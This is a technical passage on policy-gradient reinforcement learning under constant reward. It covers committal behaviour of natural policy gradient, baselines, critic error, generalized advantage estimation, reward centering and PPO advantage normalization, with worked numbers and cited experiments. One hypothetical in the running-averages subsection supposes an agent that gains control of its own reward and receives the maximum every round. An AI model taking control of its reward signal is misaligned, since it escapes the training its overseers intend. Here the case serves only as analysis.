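We can derive this collapse for constant reward. Under the learning rates that Williams suggested, each round multiplies the standard deviation by $1 + \alpha r(z^2-1)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $z$ is how many standard deviations the sampled number lies from the mean. This factor averages exactly 1, but its logarithm averages about $-\alpha^2 r^2$. The average standard deviation across many runs therefore stays constant, but in almost every individual run the standard deviation shrinks towards zero. With a reward of 1 and $\alpha = 0.01$, it typically falls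 by a factor of $e$ about every 10,000 rounds. The changes in the mean shrink too, so the policy ends up choosing almost the same number every time, even though no number earned a higher reward than any other.

### Natural policy gradient can repeat one action forever

Natural policy gradient adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the policy. When one action's probability is close to 1, an ordinary step in the logits hardly changes the probabilities, so natural policy gradient makes the step larger. For a softmax policy, it adds $\eta r / \pi(a)$ to the logit of the sampled action $a$, where $\pi(a)$ is that action's probability, and leaves the other logits unchanged.

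If the algorithm computed the exact average instead of sampling, it would add $\eta$ times each action's reward to that action's logit. Equal rewards would raise all logits equally and leave the policy unchanged. With sampling, the average change in the logit gap is still zero, but individual steps are large. At the same starting point as before, where A has a probability of 0.8, with a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, sampling A adds 0.625 to the gap and raises A's probability to 0.882. Sampling B subtracts 2.5 from the gap and lowers A's probability to 0.247.

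This rule can lock in because each new sample of A adds at least 0.5 to the gap, however large the gap already is. During a run of As, B's probability falls exponentially, so the sum of its probabilities over all future rounds is finite. Multiplying A's probabilities along such a run gives about a 59 percent chance that the agent picks A in every round, compared with zero for softmax REINFORCE.

Under constant positive reward, every run eventually settles on one action and picks only that action from then on. In this example, whatever the current policy, the more likely action has at least a 13 percent chance of being the only one the agent ever picks again. A run that doesn't settle this time faces the same minimum chance later, so it can't avoid settling forever. The updates can still average zero across runs even though every run goes to an extreme.

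*Beyond variance reduction* proved a closely related result for a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0. Its Proposition 1 concerns natural policy gradient with a fixed learning rate $\alpha$ and a fixed negative baseline $b$. The agent then has a positive probability of choosing the worse arm forever. If $\theta_0$ is the starting logit of the better arm and is at most 0, this probability is at least

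$$(1-e^{\theta_0})\,(1-e^{\theta_0+\alpha b})^{-1/(\alpha b)}$$

With $\theta_0 = -1$ and $b = -1$, the formula gives at least 38 percent for a learning rate of 0.5 and at least 1 percent for a learning rate of 0.1.

The rewards in this proposition are unequal, but its proof also applies to equal rewards. The proof considers only runs in which the agent never chooses the better arm, so the better arm's reward doesn't affect the proof. When the agent chooses the worse arm, the reward minus the baseline is $0-(-1) = 1$. This is the same weight that a constant reward of 1 gives without a baseline, so the bound holds for either action under constant reward.

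An experiment with the same two arms used a baseline of $-1$ and three learning rates, with 100 runs of 200 steps for each. From the lowest learning rate to the highest, 5, 14 and 22 percent of the runs had settled on the worse arm by the end. These percentages do not apply to equal rewards, because the better arm had a weight of 2 and the worse arm a weight of 1, so the average update favoured the better arm. With equal rewards, the average update would have favoured neither arm.

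### Committal updates

*Beyond variance reduction* calls behaviour "committal" when updates make the agent more likely to repeat its past actions, regardless of their quality. This happens when the baseline is low, because the return minus the baseline is then usually positive. A high baseline has the opposite, non-committal effect. Most updates make the sampled action less likely, and the policy stays random for longer.

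To separate this effect from ordinary noise, the experiments compared baselines that give equally noisy updates. The variance of the update is quadratic in the baseline and smallest at some value $b^*$, so baselines of $b^*+\tfrac12$ and $b^*-\tfrac12$ give the same variance. The test problem was a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy picked the worst arm about 88 percent of the time and the best arm only about 0.6 percent.

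The experiment ran natural policy gradient 15 times with each baseline. With the lower baseline, the policies quickly became nearly deterministic, and some ended on the second-best arm. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best arm, although convergence could be slower. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended on the second-best arm, so the least noisy updates did not give the most reliable learning.

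If every action gives a reward of $c$, the minimum-variance baseline is $c$, which makes every update exactly zero. A baseline of $c-1$ has the same effect as a constant reward of 1 with no baseline, and a baseline of $c+1$ has the same effect as a constant reward of $-1$. The updates have equal variance under these two baselines, as the earlier table illustrates. Under natural policy gradient, however, the policy eventually converges to one action with a baseline of $c-1$, while a baseline of $c+1$ keeps lowering the probability of whichever action was just taken. The finding that one baseline leads to the best arm more often does not apply here, since there is no best arm.

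Ordinary policy gradient showed a milder version of the effect. *Beyond variance reduction* proved that, with two arms, it converges in probability to the better arm whatever the baseline. But in experiments with three arms, where every run started from equal probabilities, some of the 40 runs with the lower baseline had not reached the best arm by the end of training. The average update eventually moves such a run toward the best arm if the rewards are unequal, but if they are equal, the average update is zero and the policy changes only by chance.

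### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned the idea of committal behaviour into a number. They imagine that the agent samples the same action $a$ in every round, whatever its policy, and ask how quickly the policy's probability for $a$ approaches 1. If $\pi_t(a)$ is that probability after $t$ rounds, the committal rate is

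$$\kappa(a) = \sup\Big\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\, t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)] < \infty\Big\}$$

The rate is 1 if the remaining probability shrinks like $1/t$ and 2 if it shrinks like $1/t^2$. It is infinite if the probability shrinks exponentially and 0 if the policy never approaches certainty.

The critical committal rate is 1. The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ is infinite, so if the other actions' total probability shrinks only like $1/t$, the agent is certain to sample one of them eventually. If it shrinks like $1/t^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the sum is finite, and the agent may never sample any of them again. Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm can be sure of converging to the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every worse action.

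They found that the rate is exactly 1 for softmax policy gradient and infinite for natural policy gradient. The softmax rate agrees with the earlier derivation for two actions, in which B's probability during a long run of As is about $1/(2\eta r t)$. The learning rate and the reward change the constant but not the power of $t$.

The proofs assume that rewards are positive and noise-free and that one action is uniquely best, so they do not cover equal rewards. The committal rates still apply, because their definition fixes one action and uses only that action's reward. With any finite number of actions and any constant positive reward, softmax REINFORCE therefore cannot repeat one action forever, while natural policy gradient can. Mei and colleagues note that sampling a small fixed batch in each round instead of a single action does not change their results.

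The proof that softmax policy gradient converges in probability to the best action does not apply here, because it depends on an average update that favours that action. When all rewards are equal, the average update is zero and the policy drifts at random.

A low committal rate does not guarantee learning, and Mei and colleagues give two counterexamples. One is an algorithm that never changes its parameters, which has a rate of 0 on every action. If constant reward ended learning, as claimed, REINFORCE would behave like this algorithm. The other is natural policy gradient with a baseline above the best reward, which always lowers the probability of the sampled action and never settles. A constant negative reward without a baseline produces the same kind of update.

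They also examined a version of policy gradient that rescales every update to the same length. It too has an infinite committal rate and can become stuck on any action. We can derive a further problem under equal rewards from the two-action example. After rescaling, the gap moves by $\sqrt2\,\eta$ in favour of whichever action the agent sampled, so rare actions no longer get larger steps. At a probability of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.5, the average change in the gap is $0.707 \times (0.8-0.2) \approx 0.42$ rather than 0. The more likely action therefore becomes even more likely on average, as well as by chance. With exact gradients, the same rule is undefined under equal rewards because it divides zero by zero.

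Mei and colleagues use their theory to explain why algorithms based on natural policy gradient, which they say include PPO, often need several runs with different random seeds. This does not show that PPO would lock in under constant reward, because PPO normally subtracts a learned baseline.

Some baselines prevent natural policy gradient from failing even though they leave the variance unbounded. With a baseline between the best and second-best rewards, every update raises the best action's probability, whichever action the agent samples. No such baseline exists when all rewards are equal. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proved that the policy's expected reward also works as a baseline, with suitable learning rates. It attributes the benefit to less aggressive updates rather than to lower variance. Under constant reward, this baseline equals the reward, so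 every update is zero.

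## How quickly does a baseline bring the updates to zero?

A baseline equal to the constant return makes every update zero, but the algorithm has to estimate that return. Until the estimate is right, a nonzero advantage keeps moving the policy. Baselines differ in how long this lasts and how far the policy moves in the meantime.

### Leave-one-out baselines

The fastest method needs no memory of earlier training. The algorithm samples $k$ answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the average reward of the others:

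$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) used this leave-one-out baseline in *Back to Basics* to train language models on human feedback. The baseline for an answer leaves out that answer's own reward. As *Long-MDR* (2026) explains, this makes the baseline independent of the answer, so subtracting it does not change the average update. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, each successful answer has an advantage of 1/3 and the failure has an advantage of $-1$. If all four rewards are 1, every advantage is 0 in the first batch.

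Leave-one-out baselines require several samples from the same starting point, which are easy to get when the starting point is a prompt. An agent that acts in one unbroken stream of experience cannot return to an earlier situation, so it needs a baseline built from its past.

### Running averages

The simplest such baseline is a running average of rewards. After each update, the algorithm moves the baseline a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the latest reward:

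$$b \leftarrow b + \beta\,(r-b)$$

Suppose the reward is always 1, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $b$ starts at 0. The advantages are then 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. After 44 updates, the advantage is $0.9^{44} \approx 0.0097$, less than 1 percent of its original size.

The advantages add up to $1/0.1 = 10$. In the single-parameter version of the two-action example, the score is always smaller than 1 in magnitude, so with a learning rate of 0.1 all the steps together move $\theta$ by less than 1. With the running average, $\theta$ therefore settles instead of wandering forever, as it would without a baseline.

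The policy still ends up away from where it started, because the early updates raise the probability of whichever action the agent happened to sample. If both actions start out equally likely, the variance of the total change in $\theta$ is about $0.1^2 \times 0.25 \times (1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots) \approx 0.013$, so the typical change is about 0.11. The probability of A typically ends up near 0.47 or 0.53, although neither action is better.

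Larger returns change the policy more. With a constant return of 100 and the same learning rate, the first step changes $\theta$ by 5. If the agent picked A, A's probability jumps from 0.5 to 0.993. The agent then has about an 80 percent chance of picking only A for the next 44 rounds, by which time the baseline has brought the advantage close to zero. The updates are then so small that the policy stays close to always picking A, even though the agent first picked A at random.

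Some algorithms average all past rewards equally instead of favouring recent ones. This works well if the reward has been constant from the start, because the average is exact after one observation, but it adapts slowly if the reward changes. Suppose an agent averages a reward of 0.3 for 1,000 rounds, then gains control of its reward and receives 1 in every round. After $n$ more rounds, the advantage is $700/(1000+n)$, so it takes 99,000 rounds to fall to 1 percent of its initial 0.7. The sum of these advantages is infinite, but the policy still settles because the sum of their squares is finite. The typical change in $\theta$ is up to about 1.1. With a baseline that favours recent rewards, using $\beta = 0.1$, the same jump in reward would typically change $\theta$ by about 0.08.

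A single average also fails when different prompts have different constant rewards. If two prompts are equally common, and every answer to one gets 1 while every answer to the other gets 0, the running average stays near 0.5. The advantages remain near $0.5$ and $-0.5$ forever, even though all answers to the same prompt are equally good. A leave-one-out baseline makes both advantages zero.

### The optimal constant baseline

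Weaver and Tao (2001) proved in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the constant baseline that gives the least noisy updates approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. In a small three-state problem, the best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4, and very near the average at 0.99. They also trained 100 controllers for a simulated gymnast swinging on a bar. The controllers converged to good policies much more reliably with a running-average baseline than with no baseline.

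The best baseline can differ from the average reward. For a single choice between two actions, Weaver and Tao recover an older formula by Peter Dayan, which weights each action's reward by the other action's probability. If A gives a reward of 1, B gives 0 and the policy picks A with probability 0.8, the average reward is 0.8 but the best baseline is 0.2. When both actions give the same reward, the best baseline equals the average.

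### A critic in a loop

A critic can learn a different baseline for each state, which solves the problem of prompts with different rewards. But it has to predict the discounted sum of all future rewards, which can be much larger than any single reward.

Consider an agent with one state, where A and B both pay 1 and lead back to the same state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is again 100. Suppose the critic's estimate $V$ starts at 0. The TD error, introduced earlier as a one-step estimate of the advantage, is

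$$\delta = 1 + 0.99V - V = 0.01\,(100 - V)$$

One-step TD learning adds the critic's learning rate times $\delta$ to $V$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update removes $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$ of the remaining error. The error takes about 693 updates to halve and about 4,600 to fall to 1 percent of its initial value.

Learning is slow because the critic's target includes its own estimate of the next state's value, which is called bootstrapping. At the start, the target is 1, while the true value is 100. If the critic instead learns from the full observed return, its target is 100 from the first update. The error is then multiplied by 0.9 at each update, so it halves in about 7 updates and falls below 1 percent of its initial size after 44. The drawback is having to wait for the return, since the discounted rewards in this loop take 459 steps to reach 99 percent of it.

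### Generalized advantage estimation

Most PPO implementations use a compromise between these two extremes. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a weighted sum of the current and later TD errors:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is the TD error. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the observed return minus the critic's estimate for the current state. Settings of $\lambda$ in between reduce noise but rely partly on the critic's predictions of later states.

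In the one-state loop, every TD error is the same while the critic is fixed, so the estimated advantage is $0.01(100-V)/(1-0.99\lambda)$. If $V$ is 90, this is 0.1 at $\lambda = 0$, about 1.7 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 10 at $\lambda = 1$. The table compares these settings with the simpler baselines. The reward is always 1, every estimate starts at 0, and the critic learns from the same advantage estimate that the policy uses.

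| Baseline | First advantage | Updates until below 1 percent | Sum of all advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, single choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running average with rate 0.1, single choice | 1 | 44 | 10 |
| Critic with $\lambda = 0$, endless loop | 1 | 4,603 | 1,000 |
| Critic with $\lambda = 0.95$, endless loop | 16.8 | 272 | 1,000 |
| Critic with $\lambda = 1$, endless loop | 100 | 44 | 1,000 |

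The advantages have the same sum for all three critics because each update raises $V$ by 0.1 times the advantage, and $V$ has to rise by 100. The advantages scale the policy updates, so the total push on the policy is finite and equals the required rise in $V$ divided by the critic's learning rate. If $V$ started at 90, for example because the agent had been receiving 0.9 per step, the sum would be 100.

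The policy can move farther even when the baseline learns faster. With $\lambda = 0$, many small pushes in opposite directions largely cancel, and $\theta$ typically changes by at most about 1.1 at a policy learning rate of 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the same total push comes in a few large steps. At a learning rate small enough to keep the policy's probabilities nearly fixed, the policy then typically moves about ten times as far as with $\lambda = 0$.

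### Reward centering

In an endless task, most of what the critic has to learn may be a constant that doesn't affect which action is best. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) splits the value of a state into two parts. One is the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, which is the same for every state. The other describes how much better or worse the state is than average.

In one example, three states form a cycle in which one transition gives a reward of 3 and the other two give 0, so the average reward is 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting 100 leaves 1.01, $-1.01$ and $-0.01$. A 1 percent error in the original values is about as large as the differences between them.

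Their remedy is to estimate the average reward and subtract it from every reward before the critic learns from it. In the one-state loop, the centered reward soon becomes 0, and so does the value the critic must learn. With a running average at rate 0.1 and one-step TD learning, the TD error falls below 1 percent of its initial size within 40 updates, compared with about 4,600 without centering. While the average is still adjusting, the critic picks up a small error that fades slowly but never produces a TD error above about 0.01.

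Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises all the uncentred values by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and leaves the centred values unchanged. Naik and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates a value for each action and usually picks the action with the highest value. In one task, the agent decided which customers in a queue to serve. The researchers added $-8$, $-4$, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, which does not change the best policy. Standard Q-learning learned at very different speeds across the five versions of the task, while centred Q-learning learned at about the same speed in all of them. At a discount factor of 0.999, the learned values were typically about 1,434 in size without centring and 0.5 with it.

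The evidence for policy-gradient methods is weaker. In preliminary tests with PPO on six simulated bodies, with ten runs on each, centering improved results slightly. Centering does not change the true advantages, because the same constant appears in the value of every action and cancels. It helps by making the values easier for the critic to learn.

Reward centering is unsuitable for tasks that end, because a constant reward per step affects how soon the agent finishes, as in the earlier examples. Naik and colleagues point out that in a maze with a reward of −1 per step, centering would remove any reason for the agent to finish quickly.

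### Errors in the current state and in the next state

The one-state loop has only one value to estimate. A neural-network critic estimates values for many states using shared parameters, so correcting one estimate can change others. How an error affects the policy depends on where it occurs.

Suppose every state is truly worth 100, but the critic assigns 101 to the current state. If the critic's estimate for the next state is correct, the TD error is $1 + 99 - 101 = -1$, whichever action the agent takes. This has the same effect as a constant reward of $-1$ without a baseline, so it adds noise without changing the average update. If the critic instead assigns 99 to the current state, the TD error is 1 and the updates are committal, which means they raise the probability of whatever action the agent sampled.

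Now suppose action A leads to state X and action B leads to state Y. The critic correctly values the current state and Y at 100, but overestimates X at 101. The TD error is $1 + 0.99 \times 101 - 100 = 0.99$ after A and 0 after B. If both actions are equally likely and the learning rate is 0.1, $\theta$ rises by about 0.025 per round on average. The policy shifts towards A because the critic overestimates X, even though both actions have the same return.

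This push can matter even if the critic eventually corrects itself. Suppose X and Y both lead back to themselves with a reward of 1. In each round, the agent chooses between A and B, takes one more step, and then a researcher returns it to the start. With one-step TD learning at rate 0.1, each visit to X shrinks the critic's overestimate by only 0.1 percent. If every policy update equals its average, this 1 percent error in X's value raises A's probability from 0.5 to about 0.99 before the error disappears, even though the return is constant.

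Raising $\lambda$ reduces this effect. In generalized advantage estimation, the next state's value has a weight of $\gamma(1-\lambda)$, so an overestimate of 1 adds about 0.05 to the advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$, compared with 0.99 at $\lambda = 0$. At $\lambda = 1$ it adds nothing, and Schulman and colleagues proved that the average update is then correct however inaccurate the critic is. They consider bias more serious than noise because more data reduces noise but does not remove bias.

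### Measurements of critic error

Recent experiments show that both kinds of error persist during training, although none of them used constant returns.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, checked a critic's predictions while training a 4-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. They took 64 answers, stopped each at 19 intermediate points, and had the model complete it at least 128 times from each point. The share of correct completions estimated the true value at that point. This value often changed sharply within an answer, while the critic's predictions stayed fairly flat within answers at early, middle and late stages of training.

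Part of the explanation is that the critic had the same target, the final reward, at every word of an answer. For an answer of length $T$ with final reward $R$, predictions $v_t$ and average prediction $\bar v$, the critic's loss is

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The second term penalizes any variation in the predictions. This would be harmless if every answer received the same reward, because a flat prediction would be correct. The flattening that Li and colleagues observed is therefore a poor guide to how large the critic's error would be under constant reward.

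The training used $\lambda = 1$, so the critic's errors depended only on the current state and did not bias the average policy gradient. They can still change the update from a finite batch, and when PPO takes several steps on the same batch, they can affect which updates it clips. Training the critic at only three or four well-separated points per answer made its predictions more accurate and raised the model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.6 to 45.6 percent. This suggests that critic errors can substantially reduce performance even when they don't bias the average gradient.

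Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, directly measured the bias in PPO's updates on a simulated running task. At regular intervals over 5,000 updates, they used about two million episodes to estimate the true policy gradient and compared its direction with the average direction of PPO's updates. When PPO relied heavily on bootstrapping, the two directions grew further apart as training continued, and with less bootstrapping the gap was smaller. These measurements came from only one training run per setting, but the result fits the theory. If the return were constant, the true gradient would be zero, so any average direction left in the updates would come entirely from critic error.

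Values of $\lambda$ near 1 have also worked better in language-model experiments. Ahmadian and colleagues compared values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that higher values gave higher rewards. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) found in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.99 could destabilize training, and that raw advantages stayed small as the policy approached the maximum reward.

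## Does normalizing advantages in PPO turn leftover error into full-sized updates?

A critic that is almost right leaves small advantages, and in the methods covered so far, small advantages produce small updates. Many PPO implementations break this link by rescaling the advantages in each batch before they update the policy. If the batch has mean advantage $\bar A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$, each advantage becomes

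$$\tilde A_i = \frac{A_i-\bar A}{\sigma_A+\epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$, often $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. According to *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a guide to reproducing OpenAI's PPO code, the code rescales advantages separately in each minibatch, the random portion of the batch used for one gradient step.

If all the advantages in a batch are identical, subtracting their mean leaves exactly zero, whatever their shared value. For example, if every return is 100 and the critic predicts 90 for every sample, each advantage is 10 and normalization reduces it to 0. Without normalization, the policy would keep making committal updates, which raise the probability of whichever actions were sampled, until the critic learned to predict 100.

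But normalization enlarges small differences between the advantages. Suppose four samples have residual advantages of 0.002, −0.001, 0 and −0.001. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is about 0.00122, so the largest becomes $0.002/0.00122 \approx 1.63$. The table shows the same calculation for larger and smaller residuals in the same proportions, with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$.

| Raw advantages | Standard deviation | Normalized advantages |
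|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 0, −1 | 1.22 | 1.63, −0.82, 0, −0.82 |
| 0.002, −0.001, 0, −0.001 | 0.00122 | 1.63, −0.82, 0, −0.82 |
| A thousand times smaller | 0.00000122 | 1.62, −0.81, 0, −0.81 |
| A million times smaller again than the second row | 0.00000000122 | 0.18, −0.09, 0, −0.09 |

The constant $\epsilon$ multiplies the normalized advantages by $\sigma_A/(\sigma_A+\epsilon)$. This shrinks them by about 1 percent when the standard deviation $\sigma_A$ is 100 times $\epsilon$, and by half when the two are equal.

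Rounding often keeps a nonzero standard deviation from getting that small. Near 100, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000076 apart, which is 760 times $\epsilon$. If half of a critic's predictions were exactly 100 and the other half were off by one such step, normalization would turn the difference into advantages of about 1 and −1.

### Noise and bias after rescaling

The one-state loop from the previous section, where the reward is exactly constant and the true value is 100, shows how such differences arise. Suppose PPO collects 128 steps at a time, with a discount factor of 0.99 and $\lambda = 0.95$. Every step has the same TD error, but generalized advantage estimation also adds in TD errors from later steps, and steps near the end of the 128 have fewer of these. The first advantage is about 16.8 times the TD error, and the last is equal to it.

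If the critic's estimate is below 100, normalization gives the last action an advantage of about −3.87 and the early actions about 0.58. These numbers are the same whether the estimate is 0 or 99.9, because the TD error cancels in the division.

The advantages depend on when the agent acted and not on what it did, so the average update is still zero. The noise is substantial, however. If the policy picks A with probability $p$, and we average the score times the normalized advantage over $N$ samples, the variance is

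$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \tilde A_i^2\,p(1-p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

because the squared normalized advantages add up to $N$. Plain REINFORCE has the same variance with a constant reward of 1 and no baseline. Normalization therefore brings back the noise that the critic had nearly removed, although a larger batch still reduces it.

A larger batch does not help when the residuals depend on the action. In the earlier example with two next states, both actions had the same return, but the critic overestimated the state that followed A. Without normalization, the update towards A shrinks as the critic's error shrinks, but with normalization and a large batch, the average change in $\theta$ is $\eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, regardless of the size of the error.

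With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of A would rise from 0.5 to 0.99 in about 200 updates, even if the overestimate were only 0.001. Without normalization, the same rise would take about 1.1 million updates if the error stayed at 0.001. The critic may correct itself in the meantime, but a partial correction doesn't weaken the normalized push toward A, which continues until the critic removes or reverses the difference.

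### A test near the maximum reward

Qi and colleagues tested normalization by training the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. The researchers reasoned that a sound training method should get nearly every answer correct on such a small, solvable set, bringing the reward close to 1, so a failure would point to a problem with the method.

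Each of the 1,500 iterations used 1,024 answers, split into minibatches of 256. The experiment also measured accuracy on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, averaged over 32 answers per problem. These problems were not in the training set, so a fall in accuracy would suggest that the model was overfitting to the 1,460 training problems.

Before testing normalization, Qi and colleagues made three changes that stabilized training. They limited how much an update could change the probability of each sampled token, kept the critic's predictions between 0 and 1, and trained the critic on the final reward rather than on a target that included its own predictions. The policy's advantages still used $\lambda = 0.99$, so critic errors could affect them.

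With these changes in place, training reached a similar reward with and without normalization. Raw advantages stayed within a small, stable range, while normalized advantages started larger and grew as the policy approached the maximum reward. AIME accuracy was higher without normalization, which Qi and colleagues attribute to gentler updates once the model had almost fitted the training problems.

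Normalized advantages can grow even though their standard deviation is always about 1. A likely reason is that failures became rare. Suppose a minibatch has 256 answers with one advantage each, and the critic predicts 1 for all of them. If 255 answers are correct and one is wrong, the raw advantages are 0 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong one. After normalization, the wrong answer gets $-\sqrt{255} \approx -16$ and each correct answer gets about 0.06. If 13 answers were wrong, about 5 percent, each would get only about −4.3. The actual training gave each token its own advantage, so the numbers would differ, but the same effect would occur.

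A rare failure also gives real information about which answers are worse, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the harm came from amplified critic error and how much from very strong reactions to the last few mistakes. The reward was only nearly constant. If every answer had been correct, normalization would have amplified only differences that came from the critic.

Qi and colleagues also object to subtracting the batch mean, because this can turn a small positive advantage into a negative one. With advantages of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.3, so the update makes the last three samples less likely even though their original advantages were positive. They argue that this hinders exploration. This objection seems weaker than the one about scale. Subtracting the mean from a large batch hardly changes the average update, and in the bandit experiments described earlier, a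 higher baseline kept policies random for longer.

Qi and colleagues then tested a larger set of about 40,300 problems, starting from a well-performing version of their method in which the critic could also see the correct answer. When they restored normalization, the advantages again grew during training, but less than in the small test. Removing normalization improved performance only modestly. They suggest that training had probably not fully converged, and still recommend leaving normalization out by default.

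Another experiment compared the full method with a critic-based baseline on two 30-billion-parameter models. On one of them, the baseline's AIME accuracy stopped improving after 100 steps, while the full method's kept improving. But the baseline had both normalized advantages and a critic with unbounded predictions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of normalization.

### Why implementers normalize anyway

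Normalization makes the size of updates independent of the reward's units. If a developer multiplies every reward by 100, the raw advantages become 100 times larger, and so do the updates in ordinary gradient ascent. The normalized advantages stay the same, so the same learning rate can work for a game with scores in the thousands and a task with rewards between 0 and 1. Bista argues for normalization because very large advantages cause overly aggressive updates and tiny ones have almost no effect, but also warns that normalization can hide problems with the scale of the rewards.

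According to *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), normalizing advantages also makes it easier to choose one weight across many environments for an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy.

These benefits mainly concern tuning, and the evidence that normalization improves PPO's final performance is mixed. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large study of design choices, found that normalizing each minibatch made little difference on tasks in which simulated bodies learn to move. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), normalization helped on some such tasks and hurt on others. The standard deviation of the raw advantages fell quickly and then levelled off in some environments, but rose gradually in others. Dividing by it therefore acts like a learning rate schedule that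 the developer did not choose. As training goes on, the steps become larger than the raw advantages would give where the standard deviation fell, and smaller where it rose.

*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning language model, compared normalizing advantages over a minibatch, normalizing them over the answers to one prompt, and not normalizing them. The choice had no significant effect on test performance or on how quickly answers grew longer. The training used GRPO, which has no critic, so there was no critic error to amplify.

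Normalization did much more harm in *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020). Each agent trained with PPO for one day on a single graphics processor to reach a given point in simulated buildings. Agents with a colour camera and a small vision network reached the goal in 46 percent of test episodes without normalization and in none with it. With a larger network, the success rates were 68 percent without normalization and 63 percent with it, a difference within the reported uncertainty. In a second set of buildings, the larger network succeeded in 29 percent of episodes with normalization and 22 percent without it.

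### Putting a floor under the divisor

The navigation study considered two explanations for the harm. Early in training, the advantages might vary so little that dividing by their standard deviation causes sudden large gradients. Later in training, a single minibatch might give poor estimates of the mean and standard deviation. To test both explanations, the study replaced the divisor with $\max(\sigma_A, 1)$ and estimated the mean and variance with moving averages over many minibatches.

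For the small network, the score for reaching the goal by a short route rose from 0 to 40.1 after one day of training, compared with 32.8 without normalization. When agents instead trained for a fixed number of steps, the scores were 61.8 with the new method, 11.2 with ordinary normalization and 63.2 with none. The study concluded that small standard deviations probably explain the early harm, but some instability remained later in training. Because the study introduced the floor and the moving averages together, its results don't show how much each contributed.

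A floor of 1 leaves small advantages unchanged, so the residuals from the first example stay at 0.002, −0.001, 0 and −0.001, and the updates still shrink as the critic improves. A larger $\epsilon$ has a similar but more gradual effect. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the same residuals become about 0.18, −0.09, 0 and −0.09.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on imagined experience, using REINFORCE with a critic rather than PPO. DreamerV3 divides each advantage by $\max(1, S)$, where $S$ is a moving average of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the estimated returns. The floor of 1 lets the algorithm shrink large advantages but prevents it from enlarging small ones. Using percentiles reduces the influence of a few extreme returns.

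If returns became constant and the estimates matched them, the gap between the percentiles would be zero, and $S$ would fall by 1 percent per update. Starting from 50, it would reach 1 after about 390 updates. From then on, the divisor would be 1, so any remaining critic error would enter the update unscaled.

Hafner and colleagues designed the floor for sparse rewards, where an agent may go a long time without any reward. They argue that dividing by a near-zero standard deviation amplifies noise, which can outweigh the entropy bonus and stall exploration. Normalized advantages also put the same emphasis on reward whether or not the agent can currently obtain any. They found no stable settings for normalized advantages that worked across all their kinds of tasks.

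The drawback of a floor is that its effect depends on the units of the reward. If the best and worst actions differ by only 0.001, a floor of 1 keeps that difference small, and learning is slow. The advantages alone can't be used to distinguish such a task from one in which all actions are equally good and the critic is off by 0.001.

### When PPO gets no reward at all

No published experiment seems to run PPO with normalized advantages on exactly constant reward. In the closest one, *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents to play a simple real-time strategy game with rewards so rare that many batches contained none. A batch with zero reward leaves the policy unchanged under plain REINFORCE, but PPO can still update from differences in its critic's predictions.

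Some of these agents failed to learn anything useful. Huang and Ontañón suspected that repeated updates on zero-reward data had made the policy settle on a few actions too early, despite an entropy bonus that encourages varied actions. They tried skipping the update whenever a batch contained no reward, and ran each version ten times.

Huang and Ontañón call the results of skipping some updates inconclusive. In a task that gave one point for each combat unit the agent produced, skipping raised the average score from 2.95 to 9.48 under one training schedule but lowered it from 8.31 to 6.96 under another. In an easier task, agents trained only on the rare rewards scored 3.30 with all updates and 0 with skipping.

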